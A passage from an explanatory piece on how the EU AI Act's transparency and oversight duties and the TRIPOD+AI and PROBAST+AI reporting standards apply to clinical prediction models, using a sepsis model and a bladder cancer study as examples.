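The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires them to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to come with instructions that state their accuracy and known limitations. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing a system understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it.

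These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The European Parliament gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that already have their own safety laws. Software that triages emergency patients is in the first group. Most other clinical prediction models that count as high-risk do so because they are medical devices, so the later date applies to them.

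The duties may also shrink before then. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* describes a new mechanism that lets the European Commission limit the Act's requirements where product law, such as the law on medical devices, already contains similar ones.

The text of Article 13 concerns a model's output, not its form, so a vendor will probably argue that a well-calibrated probability with clear instructions is enough. Rudin would disagree, and the article could also be read as requiring readable models, because nobody can fully interpret the output of a black box. The Act doesn't mention monotonic effects, and a model could meet the Act's accuracy requirement and still treat advanced cancer as protective.

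### Standards for research papers

TRIPOD+AI, which Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024, is a checklist of 27 items that authors should report when they develop or evaluate a prediction model, whether it uses regression or machine learning. Authors should define the outcome and its time horizon, explain how they handled patients' treatments, report calibration as well as discrimination, and give performance for important subgroups. They should also provide the full model as a formula, code or a program that others can run, and state any restrictions on access.

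PROBAST+AI, by Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), helps readers judge whether to believe such a study. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, covering the patients and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. The original 2019 PROBAST already included a question about whether researchers had kept the predictors out of the definition of the outcome. Answering that question for Epic's first sepsis model would have shown that antibiotic orders were both a predictor and part of the outcome definition.

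Both standards cover what researchers report and how others appraise it, so neither can stop a hospital from using a model. They have the same priorities as the testers, as does Ko (2026), an article on governing clinical AI. For predictive models, it recommends a defined target and time horizon, calibration, thresholds, external validation, and checks for declining performance and too many alerts.

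The bladder cancer study could have reported its unconstrained models in full compliance with TRIPOD+AI. Readers would have seen the negative coefficients for stage, grade and carcinoma in situ in the logistic regression's printed formula. For the boosted model, they would have received a file of trees, an AUC and a calibration plot, and no item on the checklist would have required anyone to check how the prediction changes when the tumour gets worse.
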